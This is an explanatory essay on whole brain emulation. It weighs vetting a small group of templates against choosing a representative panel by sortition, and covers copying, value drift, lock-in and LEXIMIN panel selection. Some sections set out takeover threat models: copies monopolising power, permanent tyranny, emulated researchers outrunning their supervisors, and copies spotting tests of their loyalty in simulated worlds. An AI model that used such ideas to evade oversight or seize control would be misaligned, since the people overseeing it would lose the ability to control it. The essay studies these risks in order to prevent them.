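# Whose minds to emulate first: a few vetted people or a representative panel

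## Brain emulation and why the choice of people matters

Whole brain emulation, also known as mind uploading, is a proposed technique for running a software model of one person's brain in enough detail that the software thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human, or convincingly for an animal. The person whose brain is scanned is the template, and the resulting software mind is an emulation. Because software is easy to copy, one template could give rise to thousands of emulations that all start from the same state.

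Some people who worry about advanced AI would like human emulations to arrive before other very powerful AI does. If that happened, the first few people emulated might have enormous influence over what followed, so it matters who they are. They could be a small group vetted for competence and good character, or a larger panel, chosen by lot or by election, that resembles the population as a whole.

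### From a brain to a running mind

The usual plan has four steps. First, a team preserves the brain with chemicals that fix its fine structure in place. Second, the team scans it, either by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice with an electron microscope, or by swelling the tissue with a polymer until light microscopes can pick out the synapses, the contact points between neurons. Software traces every neuron through the images and people correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a complete wiring map. Third, modellers give each neuron an equation for how it adds up its inputs and when it fires, and give each synapse a strength. They fit the unknown numbers to recordings of brain activity, which someone has to make while the brain is still alive. Fourth, they run the model and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. (The body isn't optional.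 Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the economics of emulation, expected a mind without any link to the world to go crazy or attempt suicide.)

The scan destroys the brain, so the person scanned must already be dead or be willing to die. This rules out most people before any selection criteria apply.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

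That is also why an emulation would start with its template's values. A good enough copy of a brain includes whatever physical arrangement holds the person's loyalties and dislikes, even if nobody understands how that arrangement works. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing why the program does what it does. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also says that similar motives are likely at the start, but that they might not last in such an alien environment.

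All of this assumes that the scan captures the right details, and it might not. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue about a fast-track emulation plan, the plan's proposer, davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple), argues that much of a person's memory lies in the relative densities of different receptor proteins at the synapses. Electron microscopy mostly can't detect these proteins. He put the chance that such membrane proteins turn out to be a blocker at around 70%. A scan that captured the wiring but missed the receptors might produce a working brain of roughly the right kind, without the particular memories and commitments that person was chosen for.

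### Where the technology stands in late 2026

In September 2026 an international team published the wiring of a male fruit fly's whole brain and nerve cord, which Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, called the largest brain map to date. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, and making it took seven electron microscopes running for a year. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons.

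Researchers have also used fly brain maps to build working simulations. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues covers over 127,000 fly neurons, gives them all the same electrical properties, and sets the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one constant. The team tuned that constant on a single known reflex, in which sugar-sensing neurons drive the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, were correct. That's surprisingly good for such a crude model, which has no spontaneous firing, no direct electrical junctions between cells, and almost none of the chemical signals that shift a brain from one mode to another.

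In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. It had connected a brain model to a virtual body that walked, groomed and fed. The brain model came from the Shiu model, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company wants to upload a mouse within two years. Its claim to have uploaded a fly is weak. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that a model of this type takes only the layout and the number of contacts from the measured brain. Another model predicts the transmitter at each synapse, and the modellers set each remaining quantity to a single value for the whole brain. The September map prompted many hobby projects in which virtual flies played video games. In response, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote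 in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber demo had trained it on a single track, and it barely used its visual input.

For other animals the picture is patchier. The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues, with the fly map brought up to date.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete maps | Roughly 50% | Simulated worms with some basic behaviours |
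| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch single spikes | Mostly single circuits |
| Adult fruit fly | Complete brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain model of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million, or 1% | Patches of cortex, with wiring partly inferred |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Tiny regions, in clinical settings | Brain-sized test runs with simplified neurons |

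The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain, and the team behind it had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Storing a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

Size may not be the main difficulty. The worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons and scientists have had its wiring for decades, yet they still can't reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Davy Deng, one of the MIT researchers interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information. It leaves out function, meaning how strongly each synapse acts and how that changes with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules that link structure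 to function in small animals and then applying those rules to a human scan, but nobody has the rules yet, even for the worm.

Forecasts vary a lot. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for human proofreading. According to the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, better tracing software and tissue-swelling methods have cut that to about five years and $100 million, while the McGovern Institute still estimates 10 to 15 years. The essay puts human emulation a few decades away, but that depends on solving the functional problem, and nothing in the research on worms suggests this will happen on schedule.

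### The emulation-first strategy

One argument for developing emulations before other very capable AI is that developers don't know how to make sure such AI has the goals they intended. An emulation would start with human goals, whether good or bad, and could also work on this problem. The organiser of the davidad dialogue describes the appeal as running alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue what humans want) faster, whereas other plans try to make them more productive.

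Human goals have drawbacks as well as benefits. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that a direct copy of a human brain would carry over human weaknesses, including favouritism towards one's own group, and that even copying someone like Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values. 80,000 Hours worries that the brain data might help someone build a brain-inspired AI that neither copies a particular person nor shares anyone's values. It also worries that if people later built something more capable than emulations anyway, the world would have gone through two dangerous transitions when it might have had only one. The organisation sees great value in the work only if other AI looks very dangerous and the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first.

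The second condition is a serious problem for the strategy because other AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Commercial systems already write software and hold conversations, while the best whole-brain model of an adult animal is of a fly, and it gives every neuron identical properties. Hanson's 1994 scenario assumed that designing intelligence from scratch was so hard that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think. That assumption was reasonable at the time but looks much weaker now. According to the Asimov Press essay, its author took up brain emulation mainly to limit the risks of AI, but has become less sure of that motive because AI is moving so fast.

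Three things could rescue the plan, though none looks easy. The most direct is a long pause on other AI. If human emulation is decades away, the pause has to last decades, and it gets harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper and more people can afford to break it.

The plan also needs much faster neuroscience. Davidad thought human uploads before 2040 might be possible with unlimited funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the field has room to grow. AI has been speeding up the tracing of neurons since about 2017, but the participants in the dialogue expect the slow parts to be running experiments, building microscopes, and working out what a failing model has left out. Davidad thinks that automating the manufacture and upkeep of the equipment would take something close to superintelligence. AI good enough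 to finish the job quickly might therefore be the kind of AI that the plan was meant to precede.

The remaining route would produce an approximate emulation without a scan. Trainers would teach a neural network to predict one person's behaviour, across as wide a range of recorded situations as possible, until it could stand in for that person. Behaviour alone provides little information, so they would add recordings of the person's brain activity. The network could then read a decision from the recording once the person had made it, instead of working it out. To prevent this, the trainers would use recordings made longer and longer before each decision as training went on, so that the network had to work out the decision itself.

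The open problem is whether the trained network would keep the person's values in unfamiliar situations. As in the diary example, a network can match every recorded choice through internal processes that differ from the person's. There is also a theoretical worry that predicting a person takes more intelligence than being that person, in which case training might produce a different, capable mind that imitates them. A brain scan, if it worked, would avoid that worry, but unlike recordings of behaviour, scans of the required quality don't exist.

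### How one template could come to dominate

Suppose emulations do come first. An operator makes 1,000 copies of one template and runs each at ten times human speed. In a calendar year each copy lives through ten years, so together they do 10,000 person-years of thinking.

Now put that template in a group of 100, and let the other 99 each run as a single emulation at ordinary speed. Those 99 contribute 99 person-years between them. The copied template accounts for 10,000 out of 10,099, or about 99% of all the thinking the group does. However carefully somebody composed the original hundred, the decision about whom to copy has swamped it. (Whether each copy should also get a vote is a further problem.)

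This arithmetic overstates the value of copies, because 10,000 person-years from copies of one mind is worth less than the same amount from 10,000 different people. The copies share their blind spots, and none has had more than ten years to follow a line of thought. Hanson expects the lack of variety to hurt creative work but thinks large families of identical workers might do very well in standardised trades.

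Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy must first borrow the price of its own hardware. The copy reasons the same way, and copying continues until wages in contract law fall to the least that any such lawyer will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her. If a first scan costs far more than a further copy, or if hardware is already so cheap that the first emulations run very fast, Hanson thinks that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill nearly every kind of job. Delay increases this concentration because computers keep improving. That is a problem for the emulation-first strategy, which may need to wait decades for scanners.

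Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extends the argument from labour markets to political power. He describes a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. Such a group can save an emulation at its most alert, copy that state for a short job, delete the copy and repeat. Shulman thinks this might multiply output on quick tasks several times over, and a small advantage compounds fast when economies double within weeks. A government could use the same method to staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies whose loyalties it had tested in advance, and could assign one observer to each resident. Shulman notes that this could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

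The concern is lock-in, where the early values or rulers can no longer be replaced. Emulations don't age, so they could hold power long after the founders of a human regime would have died. This is speculative, since it assumes that emulations work and that nobody stops the leading group in time. But if lock-in is even moderately likely, choosing the first people to emulate deserves far more care than choosing, say, a parliament, which voters can replace.

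### Value drift

Emulations would come to act less like their template over time for several reasons, the most obvious being experience. Most people's priorities shift over a decade, and a copy running at ten times human speed would live through a decade every year, in odd surroundings and mostly in the company of other emulations. Engineers might also modify the software to make a copy more productive and unintentionally change its values.

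Selection can change the values of a population even if no individual changes. In Hanson's scenario, the emulations that multiply are the ones who will work for the lowest wages and who value life even when it's hard. Lenders speed this up by looking for such people. After enough rounds of copying, the typical emulation has the outlook of the early templates who were most extreme in these respects, and a negligible share have the values of the other templates. A selection committee that wanted its choices to last would have to control copying and lending too.

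Shulman proposes preventing value drift in individual emulations by regularly returning to a saved state. Each copy works for a short while and consents to deletion, and a fresh copy from the original file replaces it. This would keep values steady indefinitely, but it would discard whatever each copy had learned about right and wrong. The same procedure makes lock-in possible. The more firmly the operators prevent drift, the more the outcome depends on choosing well at the start, and Shulman recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations. If the operators allow drift, the initial choice matters less, but the outcome is harder to predict.

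### Legitimacy and extrapolated volition

The debate about whom to pick draws on two ideas from outside neuroscience, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy. A decision or a power is legitimate if it gives other people reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. An election winner, for example, can be legitimate in the eyes of those who voted the other way. Perceived legitimacy is how far people do in fact accept a power as rightful, which surveys and votes can measure. A handful of superb people could reach a wise decision that the rest of humanity had no particular reason to accept. A popular decision could also lack legitimacy because it rested on a fraud.

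A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. If someone refuses a medicine because of a false rumour, their extrapolated volition is to take it. The extrapolation base is the set of people whose extrapolated volitions count. Both ideas come from discussions of machine superintelligence, in particular Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a future AI should work out humanity's extrapolated volition and act on it.

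That debate concerned an AI reading people's values, not scanning people and putting them in charge, so its arguments apply only in part. The moral question of who counts still applies. If it is unfair to leave out most of humanity when an AI reads people's values, it's hard to see why it would be fair when emulations make the decisions. The practical side changes a great deal. Including everyone in an AI's extrapolation base is at least imaginable, because adding another person might take almost no extra work, while each emulation needs a scan. Members of an extrapolation base gain no power by belonging to it, and they don't need to be competent, because the AI does the thinking. Emulated people would hold power directly, and they would start with their current values, temper and ambitions. Extrapolation would happen later if at all, and only if the emulations chose to spend their time on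 it.

### Two proposals, and the default

Under the vetted-group proposal, selectors would scan only a small number of people as templates, choosing those with good judgement and a record of not abusing power and screening out anyone who seemed unstable. A similar selection procedure has already been published. The argument for the proposal is mostly about avoiding disaster. If copying and lock-in work as Hanson and Shulman describe, one bad template could do permanent harm, and a small group is easier to test thoroughly. It may also be all that anyone can afford while scans are expensive. However, selectors will tend to recognise good character most readily in people who resemble themselves.

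A representative panel would be larger and would mirror the population's make-up. Organisers could fill it by election or by sortition (drawing names by lottery, usually with quotas for groups such as age bands or regions). Supporters can argue that if early values will persist, the people who must live with them should have their outlook represented among the first emulations, and that members who disagree will monitor one another. But a fair lottery will also draw some people whom nobody should trust with such power. Many of those drawn would presumably refuse a scan that kills them, so the panel actually emulated might be rather different from the one selected.

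Both proposals assume that somebody makes a deliberate choice, but quite possibly nobody would. A company with an expensive new process might sell places to the highest bidders. If the process were untested and destructive, the early customers would be people keen enough to risk it, so they would tend to be enthusiastic about uploading and have a high tolerance for danger. The dying have the least to lose, and Hanson suspected that many of the first emulations would be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, because experimenters might more easily get legal permission to work on their brains. Once emulations could earn money, lenders would choose whom to emulate and would favour quick learners content with low pay. In 1994 Hanson advised anyone hoping to be among the first to consider whether they could get along with people like themselves.

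## Choosing a small vetted group

A project that didn't want customers or lenders to decide who got emulated would need its own selection procedure. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) published one in *Uploading Brain into Computer*. They expect an emulation to become superintelligent eventually, so they compare choosing whom to emulate to deciding what sort of god people would like to have. To design the procedure, they looked at how institutions had filled other unusual roles, such as those of the first American astronauts, Supreme Court justices and the DNA donors for the Human Genome Project.

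They reject a popular election. They accept that the United States' few formal requirements for its president may work in a large country with some checks on power, but they wouldn't recommend this approach for the first emulation. They prefer the qualities that a legal scholar listed for Supreme Court justices, namely competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom. This is a weak argument against elections, because if nobody can check the person chosen, an appointment by experts is dangerous for the same reason.

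### From a worldwide call to a shared house

The procedure would start with a worldwide call for volunteers. Organisers would advertise on social media, in newspapers and on billboards, so that nobody misses out because they can't afford a particular medium. Applicants would read a description of uploading and its risks, give their age, ethnic background and medical history, and write a short essay on why they want to take part.

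The procedure next applies basic exclusions. Applicants must be between 21, the highest age of majority in any country, and 65, the age limit for pilots. The procedure excludes anyone with a significant brain injury, a past stroke or a degenerative brain disease such as dementia. It also excludes people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, and antisocial, narcissistic or borderline personality disorder, and people convicted of a violent crime. Members of the research team and their immediate relatives can't apply either, because they might feel pressure to volunteer and the team couldn't stay objective about them.

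The remaining applicants fill in questionnaires about their disposition, personality, values and intelligence. Feygin and colleagues want these to be somewhat long and tedious, so that people with only a mild interest give up. Applicants who can't read could answer them by phone with a staff member. The tedium tests persistence, but it won't screen out somebody who badly wants power or immortality.

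In the last stage, a manageable number of applicants would live with each other and the research team for as long as the project could afford. The researchers would watch how they treated one another, teach them any skills that would improve the emulation, and make sure they understood what they were agreeing to. This stage is modeled on NASA's training of its early astronauts, which lasted a year and included about 570 hours of classes. A long stay also gives applicants time to drop out before the scan, rather than regret taking part once an emulation is running. The team would then choose from the remaining applicants who still met every criterion.

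Feygin and colleagues mostly assume the template will survive. They worry about that person's loss of privacy and want the project to provide lifelong support. If the scan kills the template, as current methods would, the selectors' job gets much harder. The age and health rules would exclude many dying people and leave healthy adults under 65 who are willing to be killed. Some of them might be admirable, but the selectors would have to work out whether an applicant's willingness came from courage, despair, or a conviction that they personally ought to be in charge of the future.

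### Who would pass

The ideal candidate is friendly and charitable, dislikes conflict, and has a positive view of themselves, humanity and the future. Feygin and colleagues describe the candidate's values using a list of ten basic values from cross-cultural psychology. They want high scores on achievement, self-direction and stimulation, which earlier research had linked to life satisfaction. They also want high scores on benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature), and low scores on power and tradition.

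It makes sense to select for a low desire for power, though an applicant who knows the questionnaire's purpose could easily fake it. The case for choosing happy people is weaker. It rests on research about ordinary human lives, and someone who thrives on novelty and achievement might not thrive as software. Happy people also aren't necessarily trustworthy.

The procedure draws on Howard Gardner's theory that people have several distinct kinds of intelligence. Feygin and colleagues give less weight to spatial reasoning and problem solving, because an emulation could presumably use existing programs that solve hard equations. They give priority to abilities they thought would be hard to program, such as understanding other people, understanding oneself, and finding problems worth solving.

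They hope to emulate several people from different ethnic and cultural backgrounds, mainly so that the public will accept the results. People are more likely to trust an emulation that speaks like them and knows their traditions. The chosen few would also be less lonely with others in the same position. Having different values in the group plays little part in the plan, and the tests work against it by passing people from every culture who all have roughly the same profile.

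The paper's conclusion narrows the field much further. If a project had no other way to control what happened next, Feygin and colleagues think the first emulation's most important job would be to develop safeguards for humanity, so it would need experience in AI research. Ideally, the project would emulate a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one went rogue. Feygin and colleagues would also like the work to happen soon, while scarce computing power still limits what emulations can do.

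This fits poorly with the worldwide call. Billboards might reach billions of people, but very few of them have done AI safety research, and those few tend to know each other. The project's staff would probably know many of the finalists too, and the rule against relatives doesn't cover friends, former students or co-authors.

### The case for Nobel laureates

An older argument for a vetted few comes from the debate about Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004), the AI proposal mentioned above. "Coherent" refers to the parts on which people's extrapolated volitions agree. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (2011), by Phlebas, a pseudonymous member of the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the AI should start with a small group of distinguished people and suggests living Nobel Prize winners, excluding Peace Prize winners. The initial dynamic is the procedure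 the AI runs first, which it could later replace. Phlebas compares this group with the whole of humanity on six criteria, and the commenters attacked most of them.

The first criterion is whether the group is a Schelling point, meaning one that people would settle on without discussion. All of humanity is an obvious one. If the group has to be smaller, Phlebas expects that many people would think of Nobel laureates, whereas the programming team would look arbitrary. Commenters replied that great science isn't strongly connected with good character. One imagined aliens who isolate every human, make each one name a moral spokesperson for the species, and kill everyone who doesn't pick the winner. Several participants said they'd vote for the Pope, and at least one added that he'd be a poor choice to base the future on. Being easy to guess doesn't make a group good, and people don't need to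 guess if the project announces its choice.

The post's practical argument is stronger. Scanning seven billion brains would be extremely expensive, many people would refuse, and forcing them would do enormous damage even if the project failed. But a commenter pointed out that a lottery could also produce a small group. Phlebas accepted that a lottery open to any applicant could work, and suggested mixing distinguished people with randomly chosen ones as a compromise.

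The safety criterion is whether the people's extrapolated values would turn out to be kind. Yudkowsky had admitted that most people's might not. Phlebas is more confident about laureates, arguing that dedicating one's life to science takes good character, but concedes that a small group could all fall under the influence of one person or ideology. The commenters objected that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which the AI's extrapolation would supply anyway. One also warned against relying on people who are alike and have unusually large egos.

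Emulated laureates would need their intelligence, so that part of the objection is much weaker. But their egos would be a bigger concern, because they would also hold power.

Phlebas also worries about what the post calls aesthetic standards. Humanity's shared wishes might produce a pleasant but rather empty future, such as one filled with minds that only feel pleasure. Laureates might protect finer values, like the joy of understanding the world. This is the weakest of the six arguments. One commenter noted that the science prizes mostly reward Western academic achievement, and the post contrasts the laureates' values with the "relatively primitive" values of everyone else. Someone from another tradition could make the same argument for choosing monks or poets.

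The next criterion is whether the process would produce an answer. A group of similar people has fewer conflicting goals, so an AI would find more agreement among them. But if the result depends heavily on who is in the group, people outside it have good reason to worry. If the group's membership hardly matters, because the AI only picks up altruistic wishes that nearly everyone shares, then choosing a narrow group shouldn't make the programming much easier.

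The final criterion is fairness. Phlebas thinks that leaving people out matters very little in itself compared with the joy and suffering at stake, and adds that the initial procedure might later extend to everyone. A commenter replied that the worry was about what might happen to the people left out, and not merely about how they would feel. (The case for counting everyone gets its own section below.)

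Both schemes are meant to select people of outstanding ability and character, but the resulting groups would be almost completely different. Most living science laureates are over 65, so Feygin and colleagues' age limit would exclude them, and few laureates have worked on AI safety.

### Larger batches, picked with care

The person who proposed emulation without a scan took a less selective position in 2025. They wanted more than ten people to be emulated, at least once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. They thought selectors might need to choose the first few batches for philosophical competence, so that an early mistake about values didn't become permanent. If some emulations turned out to be evil, the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

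A critic argued that many people would oppose the plan because philosophically competent candidates aren't typical of humanity (they are much more likely to be atheists, for example). The critic also questioned why the early batches would emulate everyone else once they held power. The proposer admitted that they couldn't guarantee even their own place, and said that if they were among the first, they would probably try to bring in a lot of rationalists, members of the online community where the discussion was taking place. It's natural to trust people one knows, but doing so can make a temporary elite permanent.

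### Scarce places and useful skills

The simplest argument for a small vetted group is that only a few scans will be possible at first, which seems likely given how expensive brain mapping is. But this only supports keeping the group small, since selectors could fill ten places by lottery as easily as by examination. Scarcity does weaken the lottery's main attraction, which is representativeness. In a fair draw for ten places, a minority that makes up a tenth of the population has about a 35% chance of getting no place (0.9 to the power of 10). A group that small can't represent the whole world, so the selectors give up less by choosing on merit.

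The argument for choosing skilled people depends on what the emulations are for. If the job is to solve technical problems in AI safety before someone else builds a dangerous system, ten random adults would be a bad team. Still, initial skill may matter less because an emulation running at ten times human speed can study for five years in six months. Selectors could therefore look for character and aptitude first and leave much of the training until later, unless a six-month delay would let someone else build a dangerous system first. But some of what makes a good researcher probably can't be taught, however long the training.

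Skill at research also doesn't make someone fit to decide what happens to everyone. In principle, the emulated researchers could do the technical work while somebody else kept the authority to act on it. That division would be hard to maintain, because the researchers would think ten times faster than their supervisors and specialise in controlling powerful minds. If a project can't enforce the division, the researchers it chooses will also be rulers, so it should screen them for their fitness to rule.

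### Agreement

Like-minded people tend to agree sooner, and a group that must act before a rival does might need that. The benefit is smaller for emulations than for a human committee, because emulations running faster than humans can finish a long debate sooner. At ten times human speed, a debate that lasts a year for the participants takes about five weeks of calendar time.

Quick agreement can also be a bad sign. If ten people trained in the same field by the same few teachers all reach the same conclusion, much of their agreement may come from that shared training. They may all miss a mistake that would be obvious to an outsider. When a decision might be irreversible, a few extra weeks of argument seem well worthwhile.

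### One bad member

The strongest reason to vet is that a single dangerous person might do permanent harm. Participants in the 2025 discussion pointed out that some people have values so hostile to others that even a perfect emulation of them would threaten everyone. One participant imagined someone who believes in Hell gaining the power to build it.

To illustrate how group size and vetting interact, suppose that 1% of applicants would abuse the power, and that vetting would catch nine out of ten of them without rejecting anyone else.

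| Group | Chance of at least one dangerous member |
|---|---|
| 10 people, unvetted | About 10% |
| 100 people, unvetted | About 63% |
| 10 people, vetted | About 1% |
| 100 people, vetted | About 10% |

On these numbers, a hundred vetted people are about as risky as ten unvetted people, so a project that can vet well can emulate a much larger group.

The table also assumes that one dangerous member is enough to cause a disaster. If it takes a majority, a larger group is safer. With the same 1% rate and no vetting, a single ruler is dangerous 1% of the time, but the chance that at least two out of three are dangerous is only about 0.03%. Phlebas similarly rejects extrapolating just one person because that person might be a psychopath. So the risk of disaster is a reason to prefer a small group only if each member could act alone. That depends mostly on who controls the copying and the hardware,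 which the project decides separately.

Both calculations assume that members are independent, which probably overstates how reliable vetting is. The same interviewers using the same tests will tend to miss the same kind of person. Charming, patient candidates with hidden agendas might pass every time, and several might get through together.

### How power changes people

Vetting measures how people behave before they have power, but the selectors need to know how they will behave once they have it. Someone who has never had the chance to rob a bank hasn't shown that they'd refuse. Even if the selectors choose well, the values of the people they chose could drift. Feygin and colleagues themselves think an immortal mind would very likely turn malicious at some point.

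The proposed shared house is meant to show applicants as they naturally are, and it would help a bit, because it's harder to be nice for a year than for an afternoon. But applicants would know that researchers were watching and that the reward was a kind of immortality and possibly control over the future, so they would have a very strong reason to behave well temporarily. A better guide might be a person's record in positions where they could have abused power without much risk and didn't. This would favour people who have already held power, though, and exclude most of the world's people.

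Emulation would make another kind of test possible. The operators could start a copy in a simulated world, let it believe that it had gained control, and see what it did. They could repeat this with different temptations and keep a saved state only if its copies behaved well. But a clever copy might suspect a test, especially if its template had read about the idea. The procedure would also mean deceiving minds that may well be conscious, and then deleting them or deciding what else to do with them. And if the scan were destructive, a template whose copies failed would already be dead. Even so, selectors would learn something about how a person behaves with power, which they can't learn from an interview.

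The other reply is that the members would restrain one another. That has worked fairly well among humans, who are roughly equal in strength and have to sleep, but it fails if one member can get far ahead. In the earlier example of one template with 1,000 fast copies, the other 99 members could hardly have policed it. A participant in the 2025 discussion similarly argued that democracies stay stable partly because the public could rise up, and that emulations on somebody's private server would have no such power. Mutual restraint therefore requires limits on copying and speed, and members who can shut each other down.

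It also needs people willing to use those powers, yet Feygin and colleagues want candidates who avoid conflict. Such people might be less likely to seize control, but they might also be slow to confront a colleague who was doing so. A team of friends from one research field could have the same problem. The selectors would do better to include some members who are known to be stubborn and have no obligations to the others.

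Restraint inside the group protects members from each other, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the members all want the same thing. For example, ten people could keep order among themselves while agreeing that nobody else should ever be emulated.

### Who vets the selectors

Whoever writes the criteria has much power over the result. In a passage that Phlebas quotes, Yudkowsky objected that if programmers defined "wisdom" and "kindness" themselves and then had the AI look for leaders who fitted those definitions, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". He asked whether anyone would want programmers from al-Qaeda to do this. Phlebas answered that al-Qaeda would choose badly and that Nobel laureates were a better choice than humanity as a whole, so there was no need for a rule that suited both sets of programmers.

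That answer is fine for someone whose judgement really is better, but everybody thinks theirs is. Another commenter treated this as a cooperation problem between rival projects. If each plans to empower its own favourites, each has a reason to race the others, and all might do better by agreeing to include everyone. The post's author accepted this as a reason to include everyone, which would become important if several projects were close to finishing. The argument applies at least as well to emulation, where competing governments or companies could each have their own list of wise and kind people.

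The commenters showed how hard it is to agree on even a crude exclusion. One wanted to keep out psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks in general". Another replied that someone you consider a jerk or a fanatic might be somebody else's best friend or hero, and called the first commenter a jerk to make the point. Even a ban on people with convictions for violence, which looks more objective, could exclude peaceful protesters, because courts in some countries convict them of violent crimes.

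Feygin and colleagues barely address this problem. Their research team reads the applications, runs the tests, lives with the finalists and makes the final choice. Barring team members from being emulated removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they could still choose an ally or come to prefer a finalist after a year in the same house. Feygin and colleagues also look for the qualities of a good Supreme Court justice without adopting the appointment process, in which an elected president nominates a candidate and elected senators vote on whether to confirm.

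A project could copy more of that process. One body could write and publish the criteria before anyone applied, a second could run the tests without knowing the candidates, and a third, from countries with no stake in the project, could veto individual names. This would make favouritism harder and give outsiders something to inspect, but somebody would still have to appoint all three bodies. That problem is tolerable in ordinary politics because the public can later replace both the appointers and the people they appoint. If the first emulations can't be removed, the public has to accept the selectors before the first scan.

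## Choosing a representative panel

A lottery avoids some of the trouble with selectors because nobody has to judge anyone's character. Organisers still decide whom to invite and which groups need places, but they can publish the rules in advance and let outsiders check the draw. The main modern use of sortition, or selection by lottery, is to fill citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a public question and recommend what to do about it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, counted more than 40 organisations running them in over 25 countries.

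### From letters to a panel

Organisers first invite thousands of people at random. They may have to pick towns before people, and *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests ways of picking the towns on data from a German assembly on nutrition. People who accept the invitation form a pool of volunteers. The organisers then set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on how many members may have each trait. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and anything else relevant to the topic. Finally, a computer program draws a panel at random from the pool so that every quota is met.

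Quotas usually make it impossible to give everyone the same chance of being selected. Suppose 12 people volunteer, eight with degrees and four without, and the panel needs two of each. Each graduate then has a 25% chance of a place, and everyone else has a 50% chance. Without the quota, everyone would have a 33% chance.

With six or seven overlapping quotas, finding even one valid panel is a hard computing problem. Older programs chose members one at a time, picking randomly among the people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, pointed out that such methods don't guarantee volunteers any minimum chance.

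LEXIMIN, a program built by Flanigan and colleagues, works on whole panels instead. It gives each valid panel a probability, so a volunteer's chance of selection is the total probability of the panels that include them. It sets these probabilities so that the lowest chance in the pool is as high as the quotas allow. If several solutions tie, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. Then it draws one panel at random using these probabilities.

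There are far too many possible panels to list, but a mathematical result guarantees that a small set of them is enough. LEXIMIN starts with a few panels and finds the fairest probabilities for choosing among them. It then finds and adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats this until no addition helps. LEXIMIN took 67 minutes on a 2017 laptop for the largest of the ten real pools the team tested. Six of the ten are shown here.

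| Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, older program | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | At most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | At most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | At most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The older program came from the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser that has since switched to LEXIMIN. The people it almost never chose had several traits that were common among volunteers. Even if such people volunteer more often, that can't make up for their low chance of being chosen. In a typical pool, the unluckiest person's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To offset that, they would have to be over 100 times as likely as average to accept an invitation, which is impossible because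 2 to 5% of people accept.

For a panel of templates, an open draw might matter more than a small gain in fairness. In Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew the three digits live. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels they were on. However, different lists can give everybody the same individual chances, so whoever picks the list could still put allies together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) closes this loophole by using the most random distribution that keeps those chances fair.

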